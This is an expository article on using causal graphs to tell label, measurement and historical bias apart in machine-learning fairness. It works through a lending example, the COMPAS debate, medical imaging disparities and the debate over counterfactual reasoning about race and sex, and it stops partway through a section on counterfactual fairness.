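# Causal graphs of unfairness: telling label, measurement and historical bias apart and choosing a remedy

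## Background: causal graphs, biased data and a lending example

A causal graph of bias is a diagram of how a dataset came about. Its nodes are the quantities in the data and its arrows are the influences among them, so it shows where a characteristic such as sex or race entered the process. Fairness researchers in machine learning draw these graphs because a model trained on biased records usually reproduces the bias, and because records can be biased for different reasons. Someone may have recorded outcomes unfairly, or recorded people's circumstances unfairly. Or discrimination may have changed the circumstances themselves, in which case accurate records can still reflect an injustice. A correction that works in one of these cases may do nothing in another, or may add unfairness, so the first step is to work out which case the dataset belongs to.

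### Prediction, groups and a lending example

In most of these decisions, a bank, an employer or a court knows some facts about each person, called the features and written X. It wants to know an outcome that is hidden or hasn't happened yet, called the label and written Y. For a lender, the features might be income and job history, and the label is whether the applicant repays. A learning algorithm uses past cases that include both features and label to fit a rule that turns features into a prediction, Ŷ. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains that the rule with the fewest errors predicts 1 whenever the probability of Y=1 among people with the same features exceeds one half. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan would use a higher threshold.

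The sensitive attribute, A, is a characteristic that should not put people at a disadvantage. Here A=1 marks the disadvantaged group and Y=1 the favourable outcome. Predictions can still depend on A after it is deleted from the data, because many features that each correlate slightly with A can together identify a person's group quite reliably.

One invented example makes the rest concrete. Two groups of equal size apply for loans, and the bank looks at a single feature, whether the applicant has a stable job (X=1) or not (X=0). Half of each group has one. An applicant with a stable job repays with probability 0.8 and an applicant without one with probability 0.4. Among 1,000 applicants, each group of 500 then looks like this:

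| | Repay | Default | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable job (250 people) | 200 | 50 | 0.8 |
| No stable job (250 people) | 100 | 150 | 0.4 |
| Whole group (500 people) | 300 | 200 | 0.6 |

These figures describe the unbiased world, the distribution in which the model is meant to be accurate. The two groups are identical in this world by assumption.

### Causal Bayesian networks

A causal Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for each combination of its parents' values.

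In the unbiased lending world there is only one arrow, X → Y, and A stands alone. The tables are short: P(A=1) = 0.5, P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.4. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete description of a person:

P(A, X, Y) = P(A) × P(X) × P(Y | X)

The probability that an applicant belongs to the disadvantaged group, has a stable job and repays is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, which matches the 200 people in the table.

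A Bayesian network on its own only describes which variables are associated. It becomes causal when its arrows stand for the mechanisms that produced the data. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, stress that each mechanism is autonomous, so one can imagine changing one while the others stay the same. This makes the graph useful for questions about bias. If unfair bookkeeping is one mechanism and the effect of a job on repayment is another, an analyst can ask what the data would look like with fair bookkeeping and the same borrowers.

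A path is any chain of linked nodes, whichever way the arrows point, and a causal path is one that follows the arrows. Paths determine which variables are independent. Two variables are independent if knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if the same holds among people who share a value of that third variable.

Suppose educational background influences both a person's religious belief and whether an employer hires them, but belief and hiring don't affect each other. Belief and hiring will still correlate across all applicants, but not among applicants with the same education. Holding a variable fixed closes a path through it if the variable is a common cause, as education is here, or is in the middle of a causal chain.

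The opposite happens at a collider, a node where two arrows meet head to head. A path through a collider is closed to begin with, and holding the collider fixed (or anything it influences) opens it. In other words, conditioning on a common effect creates a dependence between its causes. Chiappa and Isaac illustrate this with a music degree. Aptitude, X, raises a student's score on a test at the start of the degree and on another at the end. The examiners of the first test mark women down, so the recorded first score, X̃, depends on both aptitude and gender. The final score, Y, depends on aptitude alone:

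A → X̃ ← X → Y

Gender and final score are independent here. But a low first score could be due to either low aptitude or unfair marking, and learning that a low scorer is a woman makes unfair marking more likely and low aptitude less likely. So among students with the same first score, women will have higher final scores on average.

In a linear version of their model, A is +1 for women and −1 for men, aptitude X has a mean of zero and a variance of one, the first score is X̃ = X − A, and the final score is Y = X. The best linear prediction of the final score from the first score alone is X̃/2 = (X − A)/2. A woman's prediction is therefore one point lower than that of a man with the same aptitude, even though the model does not use gender and gender has no bearing on the final score. When the model may use gender, the best prediction is X̃ + A = X, which cancels the unfair marking exactly.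 The exact cancellation depends on the model having no noise, but the direction of the result is general enough to seriously challenge the belief that a model is fair as long as it ignores the sensitive attribute.

### Three metrics that rarely agree

Researchers have proposed dozens of numerical tests for whether a model treats groups fairly, and most are variants of three.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups:

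P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1)

Equalized odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates, so that people with the same actual outcome have the same chance of a favourable prediction:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=1), for y = 0 and y = 1

Calibration requires that people with the same prediction have the same outcome rate whatever their group:

P(Y=1 | Ŷ=ŷ, A=0) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=ŷ, A=1), for every prediction ŷ

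In the unbiased lending world, a bank can meet all of them at once by approving everyone with a stable job. In each group, it approves 200 of the 300 applicants who would repay, a true positive rate of two thirds, and 50 of the 200 who would default, a false positive rate of one quarter. It therefore approves half of each group, and four fifths of those it approves repay.

If the disadvantaged group's repayment rate falls to 0.4 and the bank keeps both error rates unchanged, it approves about 133 of that group's 200 repayers and 75 of its 300 defaulters. That is roughly 42 percent of the group, down from 50 percent. Only 64 percent of the approved applicants repay, compared with 80 percent in the other group. Equalized odds still holds, but the other two metrics fail.

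No cleverer model would escape this. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove it for models that output a score between 0 and 1. They take calibration in the stricter sense that, among people with a score of 0.7, 70 percent have the favourable outcome. The scores in a group must then add up to the number of people in it with that outcome. Write p for the group's rate of favourable outcomes, s₀ for the average score of people with the unfavourable outcome and s₁ for the average score of the rest. Dividing the sum by the size of the group gives

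(1 − p) × s₀ + p × s₁ = p

If people with the same outcome are scored alike in both groups, s₀ and s₁ are the same for both. Two groups with different values of p then give two equations in the same two unknowns, and the only solution is s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1, which is perfect prediction. *Classification* shows that demographic parity also conflicts with calibration whenever outcome rates differ between groups, and with equalized odds if, in addition, the label has two values and the prediction carries any information about the label.

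The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 52 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended according to the records. Journalists at ProPublica pointed to the tool's error rates. It had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, against 23.5 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer, Equivant, replied that the tool was calibrated, and later analyses confirmed this. Both sides were right about the numbers, but because the base rates differed, the tool could not have had both calibration and equal error rates.

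Chiappa and Isaac argue that the debate overlooked bias in the recorded labels. Police patrols concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, so race affects who gets arrested as well as who offends, and the records show arrests. Equalized odds and calibration both treat the recorded label as the truth. A model that reproduced that label perfectly would pass both tests and carry over every unfair influence in it. Their graph of the COMPAS data, based on research on policing, is only one possible graph, and someone who believes that rearrest closely tracks reoffending would still face the trade-off between equalized odds and calibration. Even so, all three metrics depend only on the joint distribution of predictions, groups and labels, so they give the same result for two very different histories that lead to the same distribution. People who want to choose a remedy therefore look for the cause of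 a gap.

### From true and observed qualities to graphs

The causal approach relies on a distinction that predates its graphs. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the qualities a decision should rest on from the measurements an institution has. A college, for example, may care about intelligence and perseverance but sees test scores and survey answers. The paper calls the qualities the construct space and the measurements the observed space. It defines structural bias as an observation process that distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them.

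Nobody can see the construct space, so any claim to fairness needs an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two. "What you see is what you get" assumes that the measurements reflect true differences between people up to a small error, which justifies treating people with similar measurements similarly. "We're all equal" assumes that the groups hardly differ in the construct space, so a large gap in the measurements must come from the observation. This justifies giving all groups similar decisions. They show that doing so causes harm if the assumption is false, because members of a group with truly higher ability then receive worse decisions than less able members of the other group. They also allow a reading of "we're all equal" on which groups do differ, for reasons outside anyone's control, but the decision should proceed as if they did not. The assumption may therefore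 be a factual belief or a moral commitment, and the mathematics is the same for both.

Friedler and colleagues' examples are mostly about features. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applied their distinction to the label. The relevant outcome in a bail decision is whether the defendant commits a crime while free, but the data record whether the police rearrested the defendant.

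Chiappa and Isaac then expressed the idea with graphs, describing unfairness in a dataset as an unfair causal path from A to the features or the label. In their college admissions example, a direct arrow from gender to admission is plainly unfair. The path from gender through choice of department to admission is harder to judge, since women may have chosen certain departments freely or may have been discouraged from choosing others. The graph shows that the path exists, but people have to decide whether it is acceptable.

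The terms historical bias and measurement bias were already common in surveys of the field when Joachim Baumann and four co-authors expressed them as equations in *Bias on Demand*, a 2023 paper reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025). Their program generates artificial datasets with a chosen amount of each bias. To simulate historical bias on income, it subtracts a fixed amount from the true income of everyone with A=1. To simulate measurement bias, it leaves the true income unchanged, subtracts the amount from a noisy copy, and gives the model only the copy. Baumann and his co-authors also explain that Friedler's two spaces cannot describe a group that has fewer realised skills, accurately measured, because of how society treated its members earlier in life. They therefore borrow a further space, representing potential, in which the groups are equal.

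*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) represents label, measurement and historical bias as three small Bayesian networks and builds the chosen network into the training of a classifier. A loan simulation in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) uses the same underlying scheme, which separates latent from observed variables, and has separate settings for historical and measurement bias.

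### The three graphs

A tilde marks a variable as it appears in the data, after bias has affected it. X̃ is the biased feature and Ỹ is the biased label, while X and Y are the feature and label as they would have been without the bias.

| | Label bias | Measurement bias | Historical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | X → Y → Ỹ ← A | A → X̃ ← X → Y | A → X̃ → Ỹ, with X → X̃ |
| The arrow from A lands on | the recorded label | the recorded feature | the feature that causes the label |
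| The bank's data contain | A, X, Ỹ | A, X̃, Y | A, X̃, Ỹ |
| What is missing | who truly repaid | who truly has a stable job | jobs and repayments in a world without the discrimination |

Under label bias, the sensitive attribute affects how someone records the outcome, even when the true outcome is the same. Even a record of repayment depends on definitions and on the people who apply them. In credit data from the US Federal Reserve, for instance, a borrower is classed as a bad performer after a payment 90 days late, a new collection account or an item in the public record. Baumann and his co-authors imagine bank clerks who are less lenient towards women about the repayment deadline. The clerks record a man who pays late as having repaid, but a woman who pays equally late as having defaulted. The two groups have the same jobs and repay equally well, yet the recorded outcome Ỹ is lower for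 women, even among applicants with the same job. A model trained on Ỹ will learn that difference if it has access to A.

Measurement bias distorts a feature but not the label. Adriaensen and colleagues give a case that closely fits the lending example. A bank wants to know whether applicants have stable jobs and uses the number of days they worked in the past three years as a proxy. Women who took maternity leave then appear to have less stable jobs than they do. Repayment still depends on actual job stability, so both groups repay at a rate of 0.6. The graph has the same shape as the one for the music degree, with a collider at X̃, and the same consequence. Among applicants recorded as lacking a stable job, some women do have one, so women in that category repay more often than men. A bank that relies only on the recorded data will underestimate how likely these women are to repay.

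With historical bias, the feature in the data is accurate. Employers discriminated, fewer members of the disadvantaged group got stable jobs, and those without one default more often because their incomes are less secure. Both job status and repayment differ from what they would have been without discrimination. Adriaensen and colleagues point out that one can sometimes assume the rule from feature to label is the same with or without discrimination. In the lending example, applicants with a stable job would then repay with probability 0.8 and those without one with probability 0.4 in either case. The path from A to Ỹ then runs entirely through X̃, and applicants with the same job status repay equally often whatever their group. A model that uses job status will be accurate and calibrated, and it will approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group. Judging that outcome to be wrong depends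 on the belief that the difference in jobs should not exist. Baumann and his co-authors build this belief into their definition of historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive characteristic where, in principle, there should be none.

The three graphs are simplified, since real datasets can contain several of these mechanisms at once, or selection bias in who enters the data. Telling the mechanisms apart also requires knowledge from outside the data. *Bias on Demand* distinguishes two ways in which A can lower the label directly: clerks may record women's repayments too strictly, or women may really repay less because of disadvantages that the features do not capture. Adriaensen and colleagues simulate both with a single probability of turning a favourable label into an unfavourable one, because the equations are equivalent. If a bank finds lower recorded repayment among women with stable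 jobs, either could be the cause. Analysing A, X and Ỹ alone cannot show which, even though the bank's records are wrong only if the clerks were too strict.

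## Drawing the graph and saying what the sensitive attribute stands for

A dataset contains only columns, so an analyst has to draw the arrows from knowledge of how the data arose. It helps to first write next to each column the quantity it is meant to record. In a lender's dataset, the column "days worked in the past three years" is meant to record job stability, and "repaid" is meant to record whether the borrower paid the money back. If a column and its quantity could differ, each gets its own node, even though the lender has no data on the quantity itself. One node is enough when they can't differ, as with the size of the loan.

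### From columns to arrows

The analyst then takes the nodes one at a time and asks whether the sensitive attribute could affect this one, and by what route. In the lending example, with women as the disadvantaged group, the candidates might be these:

| Node | How sex could affect it |
|---|---|
| Whether the applicant has a stable job | Employers turned women away |
| Days worked, as recorded | Maternity leave counts as absence |
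| Whether the borrower repays | Women face costs that the features don't capture |
| Repayment, as recorded | Clerks are stricter about women's late payments |
| Whether the person is in the file | Loan officers set a higher bar for women, and the bank sees repayment only for people it lent to |

The last row, selection bias, needs a node for whether a person is in the data. Everyone in the data has the same value of that node, so any analysis of the data holds it fixed. If the data include only people who got loans, and both sex and creditworthiness affect who gets one, the node is a collider. Sex and creditworthiness will then be dependent in the data even if they are independent in the wider population.

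Few banks would keep all five arrows. Each arrow needs some support, such as the text of the leave policy, interviews with clerks or a study of local hiring. Deleting an arrow needs support too, and is usually the stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct influence, while keeping the arrow allows for an influence of any size, including a negligible one.

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, warn that people may later read too much into such omissions. For example, an analyst may find no path from race to the outcome in one graph, with one set of measured variables, and a manager may later be told that race does not affect the outcome. The paper also recommends distinguishing between kinds of doubt. Better data may reveal a missing common cause or settle the direction of an arrow, but it may not settle whether education is a legitimate qualification or a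 trace of accumulated disadvantage, which is partly a moral question. Two careful people can therefore draw different graphs of the same case. Lam (2025), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, links such differences to political beliefs about why groups fare differently.

### Record or reality, feature or label

The first four rows of the table differ in two respects. Sex may change people's circumstances or only the record of them, and the thing it changes may be a feature or the label. The simulations by Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) in *Bias on Demand* use the same two axes, so historical bias and measurement bias can each fall on a feature or on the label. That gives four cases:

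| | On a feature | On the label |
|---|---|---|
| **The record is wrong** | Measurement bias: A → X̃ ← X → Y | Label bias: X → Y → Ỹ ← A |
| **Circumstances changed** | Historical bias: A → X̃ → Ỹ | Historical bias on the label: X → Ỹ ← A |

The lending figures show why the bank's data cannot distinguish the two cases in the right-hand column. Suppose clerks record a quarter of women's repayments as defaults. Women's recorded repayment rate then falls from 0.8 to 0.6 among those with a stable job, and from 0.4 to 0.3 among the rest. Now suppose instead that the clerks record every repayment correctly, but the bank charges women more interest, which lowers their actual repayment rates to 0.6 and 0.3. Either way, the bank's file shows 150 repayments among the 250 women with stable jobs and 75 among the 250 without.

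The equivalence doesn't depend on these figures. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, the label is 1 when a hidden score is above a threshold. Write the score as αX + N, where α is the weight of the feature and N is everything else that affects repayment, and let t be the threshold. If a clerk deducts an amount β from women's scores before recording the result, then

Ỹ = 1 when αX + N − βA > t

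If hardship lowers women's true scores by β and the clerk records them faithfully, the condition is the same. Random errors by the clerk would not help distinguish the cases, because they would add to N, which nobody observes. The original bank statements for a sample of loans could show which case holds. If the clerks are at fault, the bank is turning away women who would have repaid, but if the interest is causing the hardship, the bank's forecasts are correct and it should look at its prices.

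Measurement bias on a feature can produce different outcome rates for groups with the same recorded value. Suppose women are the disadvantaged group and the bank's proxy for a stable job misses 50 of the 250 women who have one. The 200 women recorded as having a stable job repay at a rate of 0.8. The 300 recorded as lacking one include 250 who do lack one, of whom 100 repay, and the 50 misrecorded women, of whom 40 repay. Their repayment rate is therefore 140 out of 300, or about 0.47, compared with 0.4 for men recorded as lacking a stable job. Historical bias on job status alone would not produce this gap, provided that the relationship between job status and repayment is the same for everyone.

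### Sorting graphs by what a model will do with them

*Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, a 2024 workshop paper by Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt, classifies graphs by a more practical criterion, namely what could go wrong when someone trains a model on the data. Their 2025 journal article, *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning*, discusses at more length how the context affects the assessment of each structure.

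Their first class contains graphs with a directed path from A to the label, where all such paths push the label in the same direction. They call the sensitive variables in this class problematic. The class includes historical bias, where A affects the label through the feature, and label bias, where A affects the recorded label directly. The usual advice is to remove A and, if A also affects the label through a feature, to reduce its influence on that feature. People who know the case still have to judge whether the influence is objectionable.

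At the other extreme, A has no connection to the label. Gender may affect height, for instance, while neither has anything to do with passing a course. The analyst can drop both, because an imperfect model might otherwise give them weight.

Measurement bias falls into its own class, which they call blocked. Their example has the same structure as the music degree. A student's motivation affects their grades in two courses. The professor of the first course marks down students of one gender, and the grade in the second is the label. No directed path leads from gender to the label, so the structure itself is harmless. But a model can correct the biased grade only if it also uses gender, so the analyst should keep both attributes or remove both.

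In the fourth class, a blocked variable can go unnoticed. If nobody recorded motivation, an algorithm that infers the graph from the data will tend to draw arrows from gender to the biased grade, from that grade to the label, and from gender directly to the label. The two routes from gender to the label then have opposite effects. The lending figures above have this pattern. Women are less often recorded as having a stable job (200 of 500 women against 250 of 500 men), but among people recorded as lacking one, women repay more often (0.47 against 0.4). These effects cancel out, so both groups have an overall repayment rate of 0.6.

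Cohausz and colleagues' software, causalfair, sensibly alerts the user to opposing effects, but the opposite signs alone don't prove that a variable is missing. Both effects could be real, since women might have been refused jobs and also be more careful borrowers. Someone has to judge whether a hidden true feature is plausible.

### Learning part of the graph from data

An algorithm can propose some arrows, because different graphs can imply different patterns of independence. But the graphs A → X̃ → Ỹ, A ← X̃ → Ỹ and A ← X̃ ← Ỹ all imply that sex and repayment are independent among people with the same job status. Even unlimited data on these three variables cannot show which graph is right, but we know that getting a job does not change an applicant's sex and that a later repayment does not change an earlier job, which rules out the last two graphs.

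Cohausz and colleagues turn this kind of knowledge into a general rule with three tiers. The sensitive variables are in the first tier, and nothing else in the data influences them. The remaining features are in the second tier and can influence one another and the label. The label is in the last tier and influences nothing. An analyst who wants to assess fairness already knows which variable is sensitive and which is the label, so applying the rule takes almost no extra work.

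They tested it on five standard networks and three of their own, all with known true graphs. They drew 30 datasets of each size (500, 1,000 and 10,000 rows) from each network and ran three algorithms to recover the graph, with and without the tiers.

Hill climbing, which adds or removes arrows as long as a score for the whole graph improves, gained the most from the tiers. It found 73 percent of the true arrows with them and 58 percent without, and its wrong arrows fell from 38 to 19 per 100 true ones. LiNGAM looks for the direction in which the leftover noise is independent of the supposed cause. With the tiers, it found 69 percent of the true arrows, up from 52, but still drew 68 wrong arrows per 100 true ones, down from 98. PC-Stable starts with every pair of variables connected and deletes links that fail tests of dependence. It found about 55 percent of the true arrows either way, while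 its wrong arrows fell from 33 to 22 per 100 true ones. The tiers can help it only at the end, after it has oriented the links whose direction the data determine.

This is good evidence for using the tiers but rather weak evidence for trusting the resulting graph. With the tiers, hill climbing correctly identified more than 75 percent of the problematic variables, about 67 percent of the blocked ones and about 35 percent of those with opposing effects. The eight networks contained only three blocked variables and four with opposing effects, so the last two percentages could easily differ on other networks. The algorithms often classified opposing effects as problematic. Cohausz and colleagues note that this at least draws attention to the variable, but the standard advice for a problematic variable starts with removing A, which is wrong under measurement bias. They tested only simulated data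 and expect real data with missing values and complicated relationships to be harder.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applied the same combination to real records, the COMPAS data on reoffending. It used FCI, an algorithm that allows for unmeasured common causes and returns a class of graphs that fit the data equally well. The paper then narrowed the class using background knowledge, including the assumption that neither the degree of the charge nor the number of prior offences directly affects a defendant's age, sex or race.

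### When the label causes the features

The rule that the label influences nothing is safe for loans, because repayment comes after the application. It often fails in medicine. A tumour causes the shadow on a scan, and a model that reads scans has to reason backwards from the shadow to the tumour. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, work out the graphs for such cases. Let Y be whether the patient has the disease, Ỹ the diagnosis in the dataset and X the scan. The basic graph is then X ← Y → Ỹ, with Y unobserved. (Y=1 is no longer a favourable outcome here, since it means that the disease is present.)

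A scan also contains information about the patient's group, such as skin pigmentation, or marks left by the equipment of a particular hospital. Jones and colleagues therefore divide the scan into a part that the disease causes and a part that the group causes. They call a dataset unbiased if the group-related part is no help in predicting the recorded diagnosis once the disease-related part is known. An arrow from A to any of three places breaks this condition:

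| Disparity | Arrow from A lands on | Example they consider fair | Example they consider unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | the disease | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Racial groups differ in access to a skin clinic, so the clinic's data misstate how common a disease is in each |
| Presentation | the disease-related part of the scan | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because tissue density differs | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of the disease |
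| Annotation | the recorded diagnosis | Doctors consider age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar conditions | A language model extracts diagnoses from reports and does worse in some languages |

The skin clinic is a case of selection because patients without access never enter the data. In each row, no one can tell the fair example from the unfair one using observational data alone, so a person has to decide which paths are unfair.

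An annotation disparity is label bias under another name. The other two have no exact match among the lending graphs. A prevalence disparity resembles historical bias, as both change how many people in a group have some underlying condition, but the effect on prediction is different. When employers discriminate, fewer women have stable jobs, yet a woman and a man with the same job can still be equally likely to repay. With a disease the arrow runs the other way. Suppose a shadow appears in 80 percent of patients who have the disease and 10 percent of those who don't. If 20 percent of a group has the disease, the chance that a patient with a shadow has it is

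0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

If 10 percent of the group has the disease, the chance that a patient with this scan has it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 0.47. Two patients from different groups with identical scans therefore have different risks, although nobody recorded anything wrongly and the disease looks the same in both groups. An accurate model needs the patient's group, or at least the prevalence in that group, as an input.

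A presentation disparity is close to measurement bias, because A affects a feature that the model relies on. But when a bank has a wrong entry for someone's job, it could check the person's true job status and correct the entry. An ultrasound image taken at a late stage of a disease is already accurate, so the hospital would have to scan patients earlier to remove the disparity.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, use the same three disparities and add an experiment on the arrow from A to features with no bearing on the label, which is easy to leave out. They first measured how well a model could identify a patient's group from an image, for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in chest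 X-rays. They then relabelled a random quarter of one group's positive cases as negative, trained disease classifiers on the altered data and tested them on correct labels. Where the area under the curve was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to tell apart.

The same thing happens in the lending example. Suppose clerks misrecord a quarter of women's repayments as defaults, and the model has neither sex nor any stand-in for it. It pools everyone with a stable job and predicts a repayment probability of 350/500, or 0.7, so a bank that lends above 0.65 accepts all of them. If the model also has sex, or first names from which it can infer sex, it predicts 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women, and the bank rejects every woman. The graph should therefore include the arrow from sex to first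 names, even though first names don't influence repayment.

### What the node A stands for

All these graphs have arrows leaving A, and the arrows mean little until someone says what A is. In the data, A is a column. An applicant may have filled it in by ticking a box, or an official may have filled it in after looking at the applicant. Neither the applicant's answer nor the official's entry is necessarily what causes the effects that the arrows represent.

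If clerks treat women's late payments more strictly, the cause is the clerk's belief that the borrower is a woman. Suppose they misrecord a quarter of the repayments made by people they take to be women and none of those made by people they take to be men, but take one woman in ten for a man because the file shows only initials. Among women according to the ticked box, 22.5 percent of repayments are then misrecorded. This figure is correct for the group, but it understates how often clerks misrecord repayments by people they take to be women. A better graph has one node for the box and another for the clerk's perception, with an arrow from the first to the second.

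The choice of what the sensitive attribute stands for also affects whether the rule that nothing influences it holds. Prior offences cannot change a defendant's ancestry, but they could well change the race an officer enters for the defendant if the officer's impression of a person depends partly on that person's criminal record.

In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow point out that race is difficult to study as a single cause because no one can assign it in an experiment, nearly everything else about a person comes after it, and it does not mean the same thing in every place or for every member of a group. They propose treating race as a bundle of components, including skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and social class, some of which can change or vary within a group. A researcher can then expose decision-makers to a single cue, or compare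 members of the same group who differ in one component.

For someone drawing a graph, this means replacing A with the component that matters wherever possible. In the lender's "days worked" problem, the arrow from sex to recorded days runs through parental leave, and a father who took a year off would look as unstable as a mother who did. With leave in the graph, the lender can correct the proxy for everyone it misrepresents.

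### The objection that race and sex are not separate causes

Splitting the bundle assumes that its components are separate things that happen to occur together. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, rejects this assumption in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). On the standard causal account, discrimination is the effect of race on a decision when all else is equal, which requires that an analyst could change a person's race while keeping the rest of the person the same. But she argues that a racial category consists of social relations and meanings, including where its members live, what work they do and what others expect of them. If the analyst holds all of that fixed, little more than skin tone is left to change, and skin tone without its social meaning could not explain why anyone treats people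 differently.

Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann directed the argument at causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They challenge modularity, Chiappa and Isaac's assumption that each mechanism can change on its own. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. For comparison, being unmarried is part of being a bachelor rather than a cause of it, so no intervention could change whether a man is unmarried without changing whether he is a bachelor. If insecure work is likewise part of women's social position, then the arrow from sex to job status represents something other than causation. They suggest drawing diagrams of the features that make up a category and asking how its social meaning would change if those features were different.

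Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart give a related warning in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would be the same had their sensitive attribute been different. To evaluate "had she been a man", we have to say what sex is and which imagined worlds are close enough to ours to count. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that uses of such statements in machine learning can depend on an incoherent theory of social categories, and that these categories often can't be manipulated in the way the statements require. They don't reject counterfactuals in general, and they offer guidance for using them.

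One reply is to treat the decision-maker's perception of the attribute as the cause, rather than the attribute itself, as D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin do in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011). The cause then occurs at a specific time, when the clerk first forms an impression of the borrower. Anything settled before then is background, and what the clerk does afterwards can be an effect. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger makes the related point in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022) that many experiments on discrimination change a signal of race rather than race itself. For example, researchers who send employers identical applications under different names don't need to imagine what an applicant's life would have been like as a member of another race.

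A critic can answer that the name works as a signal only because employers attach many social meanings to it, and that it may suggest class as well as race. This objection doesn't cast doubt on whether the name changed the employer's decision, but it is a good reason to be careful about what such an experiment measures and what makes the result racial discrimination in particular.

Another reply does not rely on perception. Even if insecure work is part of what it means to be a woman in some society, a particular employer's refusal can still cause a particular woman to be out of work, because the category is distinct from the events in one person's life. This defends many individual causal claims, but a single arrow from sex to job status combines all the ways in which sex affects employment. Saying what jobs women would have without that total effect requires describing a society in which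 being a woman means something different, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection still largely applies to the arrow.

It therefore matters least for the label bias graph. There, a clerk sees a name and records a late payment as a default, and the bank could test the arrow by hiding names from clerks. The bank can also correct the data without imagining anyone with a different sex. It needs to know how often clerks misrecord repayments in each group, which it can estimate by checking old files.

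Measurement bias is nearly as safe when a person does the measuring, like the examiner who marks women down. It is less clear when a rule about leave causes the distortion, because taking leave may be part of women's social position. But the bank can compare recorded days with actual job stability in each group, and any gap between the record and actual stability is an error whatever one thinks sex is.

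Vagueness about what the sensitive attribute A stands for causes the most trouble with historical bias, because the graph has an arrow from A to people's real circumstances and no hidden correct record exists to compare them with. An analyst can make the arrow more definite by naming the conduct behind it and asking, for instance, what jobs these applicants would have if employers had ignored their sex when hiring. Experiments that vary the names on job applications can provide evidence on this question. The answer leaves out the effects of schooling, childcare and expectations before the women applied, so it will usually capture only part of the disadvantage.

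## Choosing the unbiased world the model should be accurate in

Calling a dataset biased means comparing it with the dataset an unbiased world would have produced. Under label bias, a bank can easily describe that dataset, which would record who actually repaid. Under historical bias, the bank's records are already accurate, so it has to imagine different ones, and researchers disagree about how. The choice of unbiased world determines what a model should predict, whether anyone can check its predictions, and which differences between groups remain.

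### True values that someone misrecorded

Label bias and measurement bias distort the record of events that really happened. If clerks misrecord a quarter of women's repayments, as in the earlier example, the original statements for 100 randomly chosen women with stable jobs will show about 80 repayments where the clerks recorded about 60. The bank can also test a corrected model against what borrowers actually did.

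A claim can be right or wrong even when nobody can check it in practice. For example, a released defendant either did or did not commit another crime, even if the police never discovered it.

### Imagining the person in the other group

Historical bias needs a different kind of comparison. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) discusses a loan case in which prejudiced employers turn away qualified members of one group, who then default more often. With the lending figures, let X=1 mean that a person would have a stable job if employers ignored sex. This is true of half of each group. One employer in five is prejudiced and hires no women for stable jobs, so all 250 qualified men (X=1) have stable jobs (X̃=1), but only 200 of the 250 qualified women do. At the usual repayment rates, 280 of the 500 women repay, compared with 300 of the 500 men.

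To define counterfactual fairness exactly, write U for the background variables, which are the influences on a person's data that nothing else in the model causes. Here they include her qualifications and whether the employer she applied to is prejudiced. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = ŷ | X̃ = x̃, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = ŷ | X̃ = x̃, A = a)

for every prediction ŷ and every other value a′ of the attribute. Both sides describe the same person, who actually has features x̃ and belongs to group a. The left side leaves her group as it is. The right side changes it to a′ and lets everything downstream change with it, by the same mechanisms as before.

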